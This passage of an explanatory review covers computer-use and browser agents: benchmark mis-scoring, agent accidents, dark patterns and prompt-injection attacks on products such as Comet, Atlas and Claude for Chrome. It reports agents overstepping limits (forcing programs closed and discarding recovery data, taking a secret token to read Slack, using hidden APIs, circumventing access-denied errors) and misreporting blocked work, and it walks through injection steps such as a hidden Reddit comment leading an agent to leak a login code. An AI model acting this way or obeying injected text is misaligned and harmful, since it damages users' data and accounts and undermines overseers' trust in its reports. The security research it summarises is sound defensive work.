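| Retries, learning what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

The cosmetic changes hurt Claude the most. The number of tasks it completed every time fell by 20, a statistically significant drop. GPT-5's drop was smaller and not significant. Software updates, pop-ups and new window sizes change real screens all the time, so results from an unchanging test environment probably overstate how reliable agents are in daily use.

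Clearer instructions helped all three models. For GPT-5 and Claude, one attempt with clear instructions did about as well as up to five retries with vague ones. A vague request has several reasonable interpretations, and the agent may choose a different one each time. "Make the heading bigger" could mean 16 points in one run and 20 in the next, and a script that accepts only 20 will mark the first run as a failure.

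This also means that some of the measured unreliability comes from the test, since a person might accept either heading. Users would probably gain less from clarifying their instructions than the study found, because the researchers could see the checking scripts when they wrote the new instructions. The simulated user also had information from those scripts, while a real user may not notice that an attempt has failed.

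Finally, the researchers extracted a plan from what had and hadn't worked in each model's earlier runs, and gave it to the agent for the next runs. GPT-5 improved from 57.6% with the clearer instructions to 61.8% with the plan added, and then to 65.1% when they refined the plan. Kimi rose from 38.2% to 43.5%, then slipped to 42.4%. Claude fell from 67.3% to 63.2%, then recovered to 66.2%.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that Claude did worse because it often works through code. The model that reviewed the runs had trouble detecting changes that code made out of sight, so its advice was incomplete. The method also relied on knowing for certain which earlier runs had succeeded, which someone would have to check in ordinary use.

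### When the test is wrong

Some runs are wrongly recorded as failures. Dong and colleagues audited 150 verdicts and found that 23 were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4 to 22.0%). In 16 of these cases, the agent had done the task, but the checking script rejected a valid result. In the other seven, the task was impossible as supplied. Another five runs left too little evidence to judge the verdict.

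| Benchmark | Failures checked | Wrongly scored |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 21.7% |

On WebArena, an agent correctly identified the five posts that recommended a single book, but the scoring script marked the answer wrong. On AssistantBench, which uses the live web, an agent looking for a restaurant ran into a search engine error and then a test to block bots. One OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

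Two AI models reviewed all 150 runs, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models had disagreed. The verdicts on the other 46 come only from the models. Reviewers judged between 7.7% and 20.2% of the 104 runs to be wrongly scored, depending on the reviewer. The samples for individual benchmarks are also small, so the audit is stronger evidence that mis-scoring is common than of which benchmark has the most.

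Mis-scoring matters more as agents improve. Fable 5 failed 14% of the OSWorld tasks. If 17.5% of those failures were scored wrongly, its true score would be about 2.5 points higher. The correction could be larger, because a capable agent solves most of the fair tasks, so broken ones make up a larger share of its failures. Broken tasks also distort measures of reliability, because an agent fails them in every run, which makes its failures look more concentrated in particular tasks than they are.

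Some recorded successes may also be wrong, but Dong and colleagues didn't check any. Checks that look only at the end result can pass work that an agent faked or did by a forbidden route, as happened in *WeaveBench*. Until someone audits successes in the same way, it isn't clear whether the published scores are too low or too high.

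## What harm can an agent do when nobody is attacking it?

Even with no attacker involved, an agent can email the wrong person, buy the wrong ticket, publish a private file or delete a folder. A reader can ignore a chatbot's factual error, but an agent's wrong click has usually taken effect before the user sees it.

Users can reverse some of these actions. A deleted file may still be in the trash, and a shop may accept a return. But users can't take back an email that someone has read, and they have to change a password that has appeared on a public page, because anyone may have copied it. The agent also acts under the user's name, so its messages and orders look to colleagues and shops like the user's own.

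### Damage that the score doesn't show

An agent can complete a task correctly and still do damage in the process. *OSWorld 2.0* adds separate safety checks to some of its tasks. The checks look for leaked credentials, damaged documents, a full disk, unsafe programs left running and several kinds of weakened security, such as adding a user to a high-risk permission group.

In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a machine-learning project and upload it to GitLab, a service for sharing code. The researchers had planted a fake secret key in one of the project's scripts. At step 36, the agent saw other credentials in a settings file and called them "not relevant". At step 56, it read the script containing the key, but only to work out how the program ran. At step 391, it confirmed that the upload was complete, with that script included. It earned full marks for the task but failed the safety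 check. Better perception would not have helped, because the agent had seen the key but never connected it with what it was about to upload.

Another agent noticed that its computer had only about 398 MB of free disk space, then downloaded 372 MB of audio files for a mixing task. The disk filled up, which can crash a system.

These are single cases, but the researchers also counted risky behaviour in 216 runs, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each attempted 108 tasks once. The agents extracted hidden application state, such as data stored inside the browser, in 30 runs (about 14%) and bypassed the visible interface in 72 (about 33%). A run can be counted in more than one of the last five rows of the table.

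| Behaviour | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted hidden application state | 16 | 14 |
| Bypassed the visible interface in any way | 27 | 45 |
| Changed the system's environment | 6 | 35 |
| Forced programs to close | 11 | 12 |
| Changed a program's internal state directly | 6 | 1 |
| Used hidden APIs | 6 | 3 |
| Reused login sessions to perform actions | 7 | 5 |

The researchers evidently didn't count every use of code as a bypass. In a separate analysis of working styles, they found that GPT-5.5 made meaningful use of code, APIs or files on 103 tasks, yet they counted only 27 of its runs as bypasses. Opus 4.7 relied more on the visible interface but had more bypasses, mainly because it changed the system's environment so often.

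The researchers counted behaviour they considered unsafe, not damage that anyone suffered. All the runs took place on test machines, which may have affected the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that a model may behave carelessly because it believes it is in a toy environment.

### When does a shortcut go too far?

The hotel-booking task with the drifting pop-up shows how hard it can be to tell whether an agent has overstepped. In one run, GPT-5.5 struggled with the pop-up and with buttons that didn't respond. It then read the website's code, found internal commands that the site did not offer to visitors, and sent them using the browser's logged-in session. It reached the checkout page with the right suite selected, stopped before the personal details as the user had asked, and earned full marks.

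The researchers consider this a violation and say the agent should have kept to the visible controls, asked for help or stopped. The user did get the requested result and nothing was bought, but the agent had filled in the room, the dates and even the price in the checkout page's URL. On a real site, a booking made this way could show a price the hotel never offered or skip a check that the normal route includes.

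An agent can sometimes take a shortcut around the screen without exceeding the user's permission. If a user asks for a change to a spreadsheet, the agent can reasonably edit the file directly, provided the file still works as the user expects. It can also call a published API if the user has given it access for that purpose. A shortcut exceeds the user's permission when the agent bypasses a restriction, uses a login for a new purpose or puts something outside the task at risk.

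GPT-5.5 took that last kind of risk while putting a spinning logo into a LibreOffice presentation. At five different steps, it forced LibreOffice to close with a command that closes every LibreOffice window, including unrelated documents. When LibreOffice then offered to recover the files that had been open, the agent chose to discard the recovery data and confirmed that choice when asked if it was sure. On someone's own computer, this could have destroyed unsaved work, and the warning would not have protected the user because the agent answered it.

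OpenAI describes a similar case from simulated coding work that did not involve a screen. The user asked GPT-6 Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. The model took a secret token from a running service's settings without the user's permission, then used it to read Slack messages.

OpenAI has also measured how often models try to get around restrictions in simulated office work. In one test, the model meets a barrier such as an "access denied" error. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another, a second model rejects an action and tells the agent not to try anything similar. Sol tried anyway in 5% of runs and Astra in none. The tests use different tasks, but the gap suggests that models are more likely to respect an explicit refusal than an error message. OpenAI adds that the "access denied" cases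 were mostly low-stakes and that it had switched off safeguards that might have stopped some attempts.

Agents can also stop at the right moment. In the *OSWorld 2.0* visa task, one agent completed nine questionnaires, then noticed that the applicant's certificate showed $12,000 but the programme cost $18,000. It asked the user for a new certificate before signing. The replacement was in a hidden folder and had the same account number and deposit date as the original, so the agent questioned the replacement too.

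### Carrying on when the task no longer makes sense

*Just Do It!?* (2025) defines "blind goal-directedness" as pursuing a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or based on reliable information. The researchers tested nine leading models on 90 computer tasks built around three patterns of this behaviour. All nine showed it at high rates.

Smaller models looked safer only because they were less capable. An agent that can't find the "Delete" button won't delete the wrong folder, even if it tries to. A low accident rate is therefore reassuring only if the agent could have completed the harmful action. For the same reason, a more capable model can cause more accidents even if its judgement is no worse.

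The researchers added prompts telling agents to consider the context or reflect on their actions, but these helped only a little. One reason may be that, as the researchers observed, an agent's actions don't always follow from its reasoning. Similarly, the agent that filled its disk had noticed how little space was left. The researchers also saw agents treat the user's request as enough to justify an action.

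*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) searches for harmful behaviour by varying the wording of harmless instructions. The new wording can't include a request for the harm, and nothing on the computer can be malicious. The study excludes ordinary mistakes, such as when an agent understands the request but clicks the wrong place. Behaviour counts only if the agent works towards a harmful outcome that the user didn't want and its written reasoning, where available, shows this.

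This definition separates bad aim from bad judgement, which need different remedies. A better grounding model could prevent a misplaced click, but it would only help an agent carry out a harmful plan more accurately. The definition also leaves out a lot of harm. The agent that uploaded the secret key probably wouldn't qualify, because it was trying to hand in a project, but the owner would still have had to replace the key.

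### Pages designed to mislead people

Some websites use dark patterns, which are designs that steer visitors into choices that benefit the site's owner. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) gives the examples of a pop-up that tricks users into granting permissions and a shop that slips an extra service into the basket. A shopping agent may pay for that service along with everything else in the basket. Unlike prompt injection, dark patterns don't require instructions aimed at an AI model.

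That study runs agents through scenarios in a test environment called TrickyArena. *SusBench* (2025) also tests whether computer-use agents fall for designs known to mislead people.

A two-phase experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that agents fall for dark patterns. People do so because they click through out of habit or take mental shortcuts, whereas agents often do so because protecting the user isn't part of their procedure or because they put finishing the task first. For example, an agent booking a flight may leave a pre-ticked insurance box ticked because unticking it isn't necessary to complete the booking.

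Supervising the agent added to people's mental workload and could narrow their attention so much that they missed other things on the page. A user checking that the agent has picked the right flight may not notice the insurance either.

An agent can also act on misleading evidence. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) presents the same task twice, once with a clear chart and once with a misleading one. For example, a chart whose axis starts at 95 instead of zero can make a small fall in sales look like a collapse, which might lead the agent to cancel an order. Agents fail many tasks anyway, so both versions keep the same available actions and scoring to isolate the chart's effect. If an agent chose correctly in 80% of the clear versions and 60% of the misleading ones, the researchers could attribute the 20-point difference to the charts.

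### OpenAI's accident tests

OpenAI tests its models in realistic workplace applications for email, messaging, browsing, sales and project management. It deliberately makes accidents likely by using ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but every task has a safe solution. The table shows how often the models caused each kind of harm. OpenAI ran the test with and without its confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model should ask for the user's approval. Ordinary users get this policy by default.

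| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data disclosure | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
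| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some categories have rates above the overall rate, so each category presumably covers only the tasks where that harm was possible. Without the policy, Sol made unauthorised transactions in more than a third of the tasks in that category. Astra's most persistent problem was disclosing data, which it did about equally often with and without the policy.

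Astra may still sometimes delete things it shouldn't, despite the zeros. If a model causes no accidents in *n* independent tasks, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true accident rate is about 3/*n*, or 3% after 100 tasks.

### What does "89% less often" mean?

In its marketing to businesses, OpenAI reports a larger improvement. It says Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol and 74.7% less often than Claude Fable 5.1 on an internal computer-use safety benchmark. The benchmark used some of the hardest scenarios in business use, in which an agent might expose confidential information, share a dashboard too widely or delete data.

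The announcement doesn't give the rate at which any of the models caused such outcomes. If Sol caused them in half of its tasks, Astra would cause them in 55 of every 1,000. If Sol caused them in 1% of tasks, Astra would cause them in about 1 of every 1,000. A company might accept the second risk but not the first. The percentage also doesn't show how serious the remaining accidents were, or whether the test was large enough to measure them reliably.

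The system card gives absolute rates, but they don't match the advertised 89% reduction. Astra's overall rate was 82% lower than Sol's without the confirmation policy and 62.5% lower with it. The 89% may come from a comparison in OpenAI's launch announcement, which used a generic harness for models from different companies and left out the usual protections. ChatGPT users have those protections, so the 62.5% reduction is probably closer to what they would notice.

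A relative figure also depends on the model chosen for comparison. By OpenAI's percentages, Astra's accident rate was 11% of Sol's and about 25% of Fable 5.1's, so Fable's must have been about 43% of Sol's. Much of Astra's 89% reduction relative to Sol therefore reflects how poorly Sol did. A critical review, *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, likewise describes Sol as "a lot worse at this than Opus and Fable".

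Serious incidents can be rare in everyday tasks that nobody has designed to provoke them. OpenAI replayed the last part of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tools, and had a monitoring model flag behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Sol received 73 serious flags and Astra 34, which is 53% fewer but a difference of only about seven incidents per 10,000 tasks. Coding differs from clicking through a browser, so these rates don't carry over to screen work.

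Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of those tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Expressed awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though awareness that doesn't appear in the reasoning still could.

### Obstacles the agent doesn't mention

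An honest report often lets the user repair an accident or finish incomplete work. For example, if the agent sends five of six invitations and says that one address failed, the user can send the last one. If it just says "Done", the user doesn't know that the sixth guest still needs an invitation.

Agents often stop or declare a task complete too soon. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 did so in 90 of 108 runs and Opus 4.7 in 86. The label covers both leaving out important work and failing to check the result properly, so a run can count even if the agent didn't knowingly mislead anyone.

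OpenAI tests more directly for misleading reports. One test gives the model a task that requires a web search, but the search tool doesn't work, and the model's answer should disclose this. Sol's answers left out the failure 10 times as often as Astra's. In coding tasks, Sol gave misleading accounts of its work four times as often as Astra. OpenAI's products include instructions against such behaviour, but OpenAI ran both tests without them.

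According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's summary that the new models were otherwise similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. He argues that similar scores amount to losing ground, because he expects the challenge to grow and such tests to become more misleading.

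If users rely on an agent's reports, taking fewer improper actions doesn't make up for worse reporting. Suppose one agent meets an obstacle in 10 of 100 tasks and mentions it nine times, while another meets an obstacle in eight and mentions it four times. The second agent leaves its user unaware of four obstacles instead of one. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions, so the risk also depends on which product the model runs in.

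## Why can a web page give an agent orders?

A model receives the user's request and the content of a web page as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence reliably shows which parts the model should obey. If the page contains text that reads like an instruction, the model may carry it out as if the user had asked for it. This makes prompt injection possible. The damage depends on what the agent can reach, and a browser agent can often reach every account its user is signed in to.

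### How a model judges who is speaking

Providers label each part of a model's input as coming from the developer, the user, the model itself or a tool such as a browser. They train the model to treat text from the developer and the user as instructions, and a tool's output only as information.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these labels work inside the model. They put the same passages of web text under five different labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. The researchers then applied it to a conversation about gardening with a small open model. Text in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct label, 83%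 with no label and the same 85% under a label that attributed it to the user.

Other models showed the same weakness with text that sounded like a user's message but had a tool's label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the model was least confused about the text's source to 70% when it was most confused. This is only a correlation, but a separate chat experiment suggests that style is a cause. When the researchers changed the style of injected text but kept its argument, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

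Models still reject many injections. They could do this by recognising that the text came from a web page, which would protect them whatever the wording, or by recognising a familiar kind of attack from training, which helps less against new ones. Ye and colleagues think current models mostly do the latter, because models with near-perfect scores on standard tests still fail when skilled people adapt their attacks.

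An agent that ignored every instruction on a web page would fail at ordinary tasks a user may ask for, such as following a recipe or completing the steps in a setup guide. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that following instructions in text is what makes language models useful. The agent has to work out which of a page's instructions its user meant it to follow.

### Why the database comparison breaks down

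Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. When someone types a name into a website's search box, the site inserts the name into an SQL command that looks it up. If the programmer wrote the site carelessly, the database may run part of the visitor's text as a command.

Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database then treats the text as a name to look up, whatever it contains.

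David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists. A database has separate mechanisms for commands and data, whereas a language model handles both with one mechanism, which predicts the next token from all the text so far.

The post goes slightly too far when it says that a model makes no distinction between instructions and data. Ye and colleagues' classifier could identify the labels on neutral text, so models do register them. But a label is only one of several clues a model uses, and an attacker's wording can outweigh it. A parameterised query avoids this problem because the database never interprets the visitor's text as a command.

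Developers can therefore make prompt injection less likely, but they may never eliminate it. David C advises against using a language model in any system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also warns that prompt injection could follow the same course as SQL injection. Researchers described that attack in the 1990s, but it peaked only around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them.

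### What a screen adds

Injected text can also mislead a chatbot that summarises a document, but if the chatbot has no tools, the only damage is a bad summary. A browser agent reads far more untrusted text and can act on it.

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways for an attacker's content to reach a browser agent. The attacker can run a website, post text or images on a site that the user trusts, or place an advertisement that a trusted page displays in a frame. Visiting only reputable sites therefore doesn't protect the user. A shop's product page may combine the shop's own description, reviews by strangers and the last digits of the user's saved card. All of it comes from the same web address, and only the shop knows who wrote which part.

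*BrowseSafe++* (2026) cites attacks that put instructions in images or interface elements instead of ordinary text, and others that slow an agent down by making it reason unnecessarily. Some agents also read page elements that the site hides from human visitors, so a user looking at the same page may see nothing suspicious.

The effects of a browser agent's actions are also harder to predict. If an agent calls a tool for sending email, the call shows that an email is about to go out. If the agent clicks, the harness receives only the position or the element. Whether the click opens a link or deletes an account depends on the website's code, which the harness doesn't control.

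Finally, the agent acts through the user's logged-in sessions, so a website can't distinguish the agent's requests from the user's. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that an attacker who takes control of such an agent could compromise any data or service the browser can reach.

### Three conditions for theft

According to Willison, an attacker can steal data through an agent when the agent has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can send data out.

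An email account meets all three by itself. It holds private messages, anyone can send a message to it, and the agent can reply. A browser agent with signed-in accounts meets them too, since it can open the user's order history, read a stranger's review and submit a form.

Removing any one of the conditions prevents this kind of theft. For example, an agent in a signed-out browser can safely read hostile pages if the user hasn't told it anything private. Willison notes that companies usually fixed reported thefts by blocking the agent's means of sending data out. That is difficult in a browser, because submitting a form or even opening a web address sends data to a website, and an agent that could do neither would be of little use for most tasks.

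The three conditions apply only to data theft. An attacker who wants the agent to buy something or change a setting doesn't need to get any data out. Zverev and colleagues give the example of an advertisement on a shopping site that causes the agent to make an unauthorised purchase with the user's saved payment method.

### The confused deputy

In that example, the agent is allowed to use the saved card, but it uses it for the wrong person. Computer scientists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that has been tricked into misusing authority it legitimately holds.

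The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also choose a file for the compiler to write debugging output to. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

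Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the company and the user. The compiler should have used only the user's authority when it wrote the debugging output, but it had no way to specify this. His solution is a "capability", a single item that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. With capabilities, the user could have directed the output only to files they had the right to change.

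Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, finds the same structure in browser agents, which use the authority of the user's session to act on something the page supplies. In one test, the user asked for a summary of a page about billing exports. Text on the page led the agent to approve a third party's request for access to the user's account, and the agent then reported the approval as progress. Every attack in the main evaluation succeeded when no defense was in place, with both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. The test site made this easier than some real services would, because it didn't ask for a password or any other confirmation at the approval step.

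Another of Hossen's tests is harder to judge. The user asked the agent to complete the pending setup tasks in a guide, and the guide supplied an outside address to receive the account's billing events. The user had authorised setup work in general but had not chosen where the billing data should go, so an agent can stay within the kind of work it was given and still send data to an attacker.

Agents can also confuse two similar requests when the page contains no attack. In another test, the user authorised access to one account, but the page displayed a request for access to another with a similar name. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the page's request in all five runs, while GPT-5.5 never did.

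Websites defend against two older attacks of this type, but those defences don't stop an agent. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile site makes the user's browser send a request to another site, with the user's login attached. Sites block this by checking that the request came from their own form. In clickjacking, a hostile page disguises another site's genuine button so that the user clicks it. Sites block this by refusing to appear inside other pages. An agent opens the genuine page and submits the genuine form, so neither defence blocks it.

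### A bank and a forum in two tabs

The main protection between websites is the same-origin policy, a browser rule from 1995 that stops one website from reading another website's data. Two pages have the same origin if their protocol (such as HTTPS), host name and port number all match.

Suppose a user has a bank open in one tab and a forum in another. The forum's page can run scripts, which are small programs inside the page. If a script tries to read the user's balance from the bank's page, the browser compares the two pages' origins and blocks the attempt. The same rule applies when one site displays another in a frame. This rule is why people can usually open an unfamiliar site without first logging out of their bank.

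The policy restricts only scripts. The user can still copy the balance and paste it into a forum post, because browsers are designed on the assumption that a user who does this intends to.

An agent can do the same copying without the user's knowledge. Suppose the user asks it to check a payment at the bank and then answer a question on the forum. When the agent opens the forum, its history still contains the bank details. A hostile post could mislead it into including those details in its answer. No script has read the bank's page, so the same-origin policy doesn't apply.

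Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, tested this kind of transfer in five browsers with built-in agents, mostly on imitation websites. All five leaked data from one site to another under attack.

One leak didn't require an attacker. The researchers placed a private page from one site in a frame on another site's page. They asked the agent in BrowserOS, an open-source browser, to summarise the whole page and enter the summary in a text box. The agent copied the private data every time. The request made this mistake likely because it covered everything on the page. The researchers saw no leaks when the agent visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained injected text.

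Trail of Bits recommends that developers apply the same-origin policy to agents, but Zverev and colleagues argue that this would be neither sufficient nor necessary. It would not stop an agent from copying private account details into a public comment on the same site. It would also interrupt legitimate work, such as copying laptop specifications from several shops into a note-taking app. In their test, 22 of the 56 ordinary tasks required moving data between sites. Whether a transfer is acceptable depends on what the user wants, which can't be determined from the pages' origins.

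### The Washington study of seven browsers

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington examined seven agentic browsers in late January and early February 2026. They assumed that some injections will succeed and asked what the browser would then let the agent do. They didn't try to develop sophisticated injections themselves.

They tested three groups of abilities:

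- what the agent reads, including embedded pages, other tabs and hidden elements
- what it does with input, including reading passwords, typing, and following instructions on a page
- what it remembers from one tab or conversation to the next

Most of the test pages contained statements about the animals that a fictional Alice likes. For example, only the embedded page mentioned horses, so an agent that included horses in its answer must have read that page. The researchers recorded an ability if they saw it once. When an agent didn't do what they asked, they tried at least three times in new chats. This method can show what an agent is able to do, but it doesn't measure how often the agent does it.

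The table shows the results that matter most for moving data between sites. In the last test, the user told the agent to take any actions the page specified.

| Browser and agent | Reads an embedded page from another site | Reads another site's tab | Types when the user asks | Types when the page asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
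| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

The greatest risk comes from combining these abilities. Copilot could read tabs open on other sites without asking, but it couldn't type into a page, so an attacker would have had trouble getting the data out. Atlas in Agent Mode couldn't read other tabs, but it could read embedded pages and type. Both it and Claude for Chrome could also read passwords that the screen showed only as dots.

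A "no" in the table may mean that the agent can't do something or that its model refused. Firefox is limited by design. It sends the model only the page's main text, and only after the user clicks a button. Claude, Comet and Gemini could type, but their models refused to follow the page's instructions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner caution that a more sophisticated injection might overcome such a refusal.

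### What the study demonstrated and what it inferred

The study demonstrated data theft on one product, Atlas in Agent Mode. In one version of the attack, a page stole the content of another site's page embedded in it. In the other, the embedded page stole the content of the page around it. The researchers used their own test pages and a simplified injection, and no real user's data was at risk.

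The second version is more worrying in practice. It corresponds to an advertisement on an email site stealing the contents of the user's messages. The first version is harder to carry out on the real web, because many sensitive sites block other pages from embedding them, and browsers may withhold the user's login from embedded sites.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner inferred that the same theft would be possible with Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. All three agents could read embedded pages from other sites and enter text, so a successful injection could combine the two. But they didn't find an injection that worked on any of the three. They showed that the browser wouldn't stop the theft, but not how hard it would be to get past the model.

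They also described an attack in which one site makes the agent act on another. This is especially dangerous with Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that can run its own code inside any page. In a demonstration, the agent followed instructions in an embedded page and changed the surrounding page, which belonged to a different site. It did so only after the user explicitly confirmed the action, so the demonstration showed that the agent could make such a change but was not a working attack.

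The third attack would plant false information in the agent's memory, without needing an injection. A phishing site might give a false phone number for the user's bank, and the agent might repeat it weeks later, when it no longer connects the number with that site. The researchers didn't carry out this attack, but they saw agents mix information from different sites. Near the end of the tests, Comet listed animals that Alice had mentioned on several pages.

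Later tests by Wang and colleagues fill part of the gap, because the user made an ordinary request and the injected text came only from the page. Atlas leaked data in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet also leaked data with each of the three models tested. Neither agent could read another site's tab, but this didn't prevent the leaks because the data travelled through the agent's history, not through embedded pages. Wang and colleagues did not test Chrome with Gemini or Claude for Chrome, so the case for those two still rests on inference.

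### How the companies replied

Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave every company more than 60 days' notice before publishing. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings and sent what the researchers called thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection. Anthropic and Firefox didn't reply. Perplexity didn't reply either, according to the paper, but it declined the report according to a later University of Washington account.

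OpenAI described the demonstration correctly, since the injection was simplified. But the researchers were studying what would limit the damage after an injection succeeded, and in Atlas very little would. That matters because, as they note, OpenAI has acknowledged that a model can't be made completely resistant to prompt injection.

Microsoft partly funded the study through gifts, and its Edge browser was among those with stronger protection. The results don't seem to favour Edge unfairly. It was safer mainly because it did less, and the researchers published their test pages so others can repeat the work.

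The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. The researchers' public FAQ is milder, advising caution in general and warning particularly against Claude for Chrome because it can run code in web pages.

The Washington results may not apply to the products that replaced Atlas. An attacker could probably reach less through ChatGPT's cloud browser than through the Chrome plugin, because the plugin uses the user's existing logins and the cloud browser starts without them.

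## How often do attacks on these agents succeed?

In Anthropic's browser tests from late 2025, 8 to 14% of attacks succeeded when the models had no extra safeguards. In comparable tests of its strongest 2026 models, fewer than 1% succeeded. Over the same period, security researchers took control of agents in most well-known products, sometimes using only an email or a comment under a post. A user's risk also depends on how often the agent comes across hostile content, which nobody has measured well.

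### Brave's attacks on Comet

In August 2025, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib described an attack on Perplexity's browser, Comet, in *Agentic Browser Security*. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was building its own agent.

In their demonstration, a user opened a Reddit post and clicked Comet's button to summarise the page. A comment under the post contained hidden instructions, and the agent followed them. Without any further action by the user, it looked up the user's email address, had Perplexity send a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted the address and the code in a reply to the comment. The attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account.

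Perplexity made a first fix within two days of the report, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. A test on August 13 suggested that the problem was gone, so Brave published its findings a week later. Further testing then showed that Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of attack.

Two months later, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib showed that Comet would also obey text in a screenshot too faint for a person to notice. Another browser, Fellou, showed some resistance to hidden instructions but obeyed visible ones on a page the user had only asked it to open. Brave also found a prompt injection vulnerability in Opera Neon and temporarily withheld the details at Opera's request. Brave's timeline for Comet and Fellou lists no fixes, and Willison noted that it wasn't clear whether either company had made one.

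### LayerX's puzzle

LayerX tested five browsers and Claude's Chrome extension with a web page containing a puzzle. The puzzle rewarded deliberately wrong answers, which led the agents to treat the usual rules as suspended. In the last step, all six agents followed instructions to go to the user's work account on GitHub, copy some login credentials and hand them over.

The credentials were in a harmless file that LayerX prepared for the test. The user also had to ask the agent to play a game on the attacker's page, a less common request than summarising a page or an inbox.

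*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the results in June, but LayerX had notified most of the companies in October 2025 and Anthropic in January 2026. The results therefore apply to the products as they were at least five months before the article. The table gives LayerX's account of what the companies did.

| Product | Company's response, according to LayerX |
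|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Fixed |
| Claude's Chrome extension | Attempted a fix, which failed |
| Comet | Closed the report without acting |
| Fellou, Genspark and Sigma | No reply |

LayerX sells protection for agentic browsers, so it benefits when customers worry about these browsers. Mascellino contacted the companies for comment, but his article contains no replies.

### Zenity's attacks on five browsers

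In August 2026, Zenity presented attacks on five products at the Black Hat security conference, as CTech reported. The table gives examples from Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*.

| Product | What the agent did for the attacker |
|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Copied the user's Gmail, shared their whole Google Drive and helped take over their Slack, X and Claude accounts |
| Comet | Read files on the computer and took over the user's password vault |
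| ChatGPT Atlas | Sent phishing messages from the user's WhatsApp and had goods sent to the attacker at the user's expense |
| Gemini in Chrome | Gave the attacker control of the computer and deleted servers in the user's cloud account |
| Copilot in Edge | Damaged a database and leaked the user's browsing history |

Zenity calls these "zero-click" attacks, although the users did give their agents an ordinary task, such as summarising new email or accepting a meeting invitation. One of the techniques, which plants false entries in the browsing history for the agent to read later, does require the user or the agent to click.

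Protections in some of the products failed. The attack on Claude worked even in the mode that asks for approval before acting. Atlas couldn't press Amazon's final purchase button, so it asked Amazon's shopping assistant to place the order.

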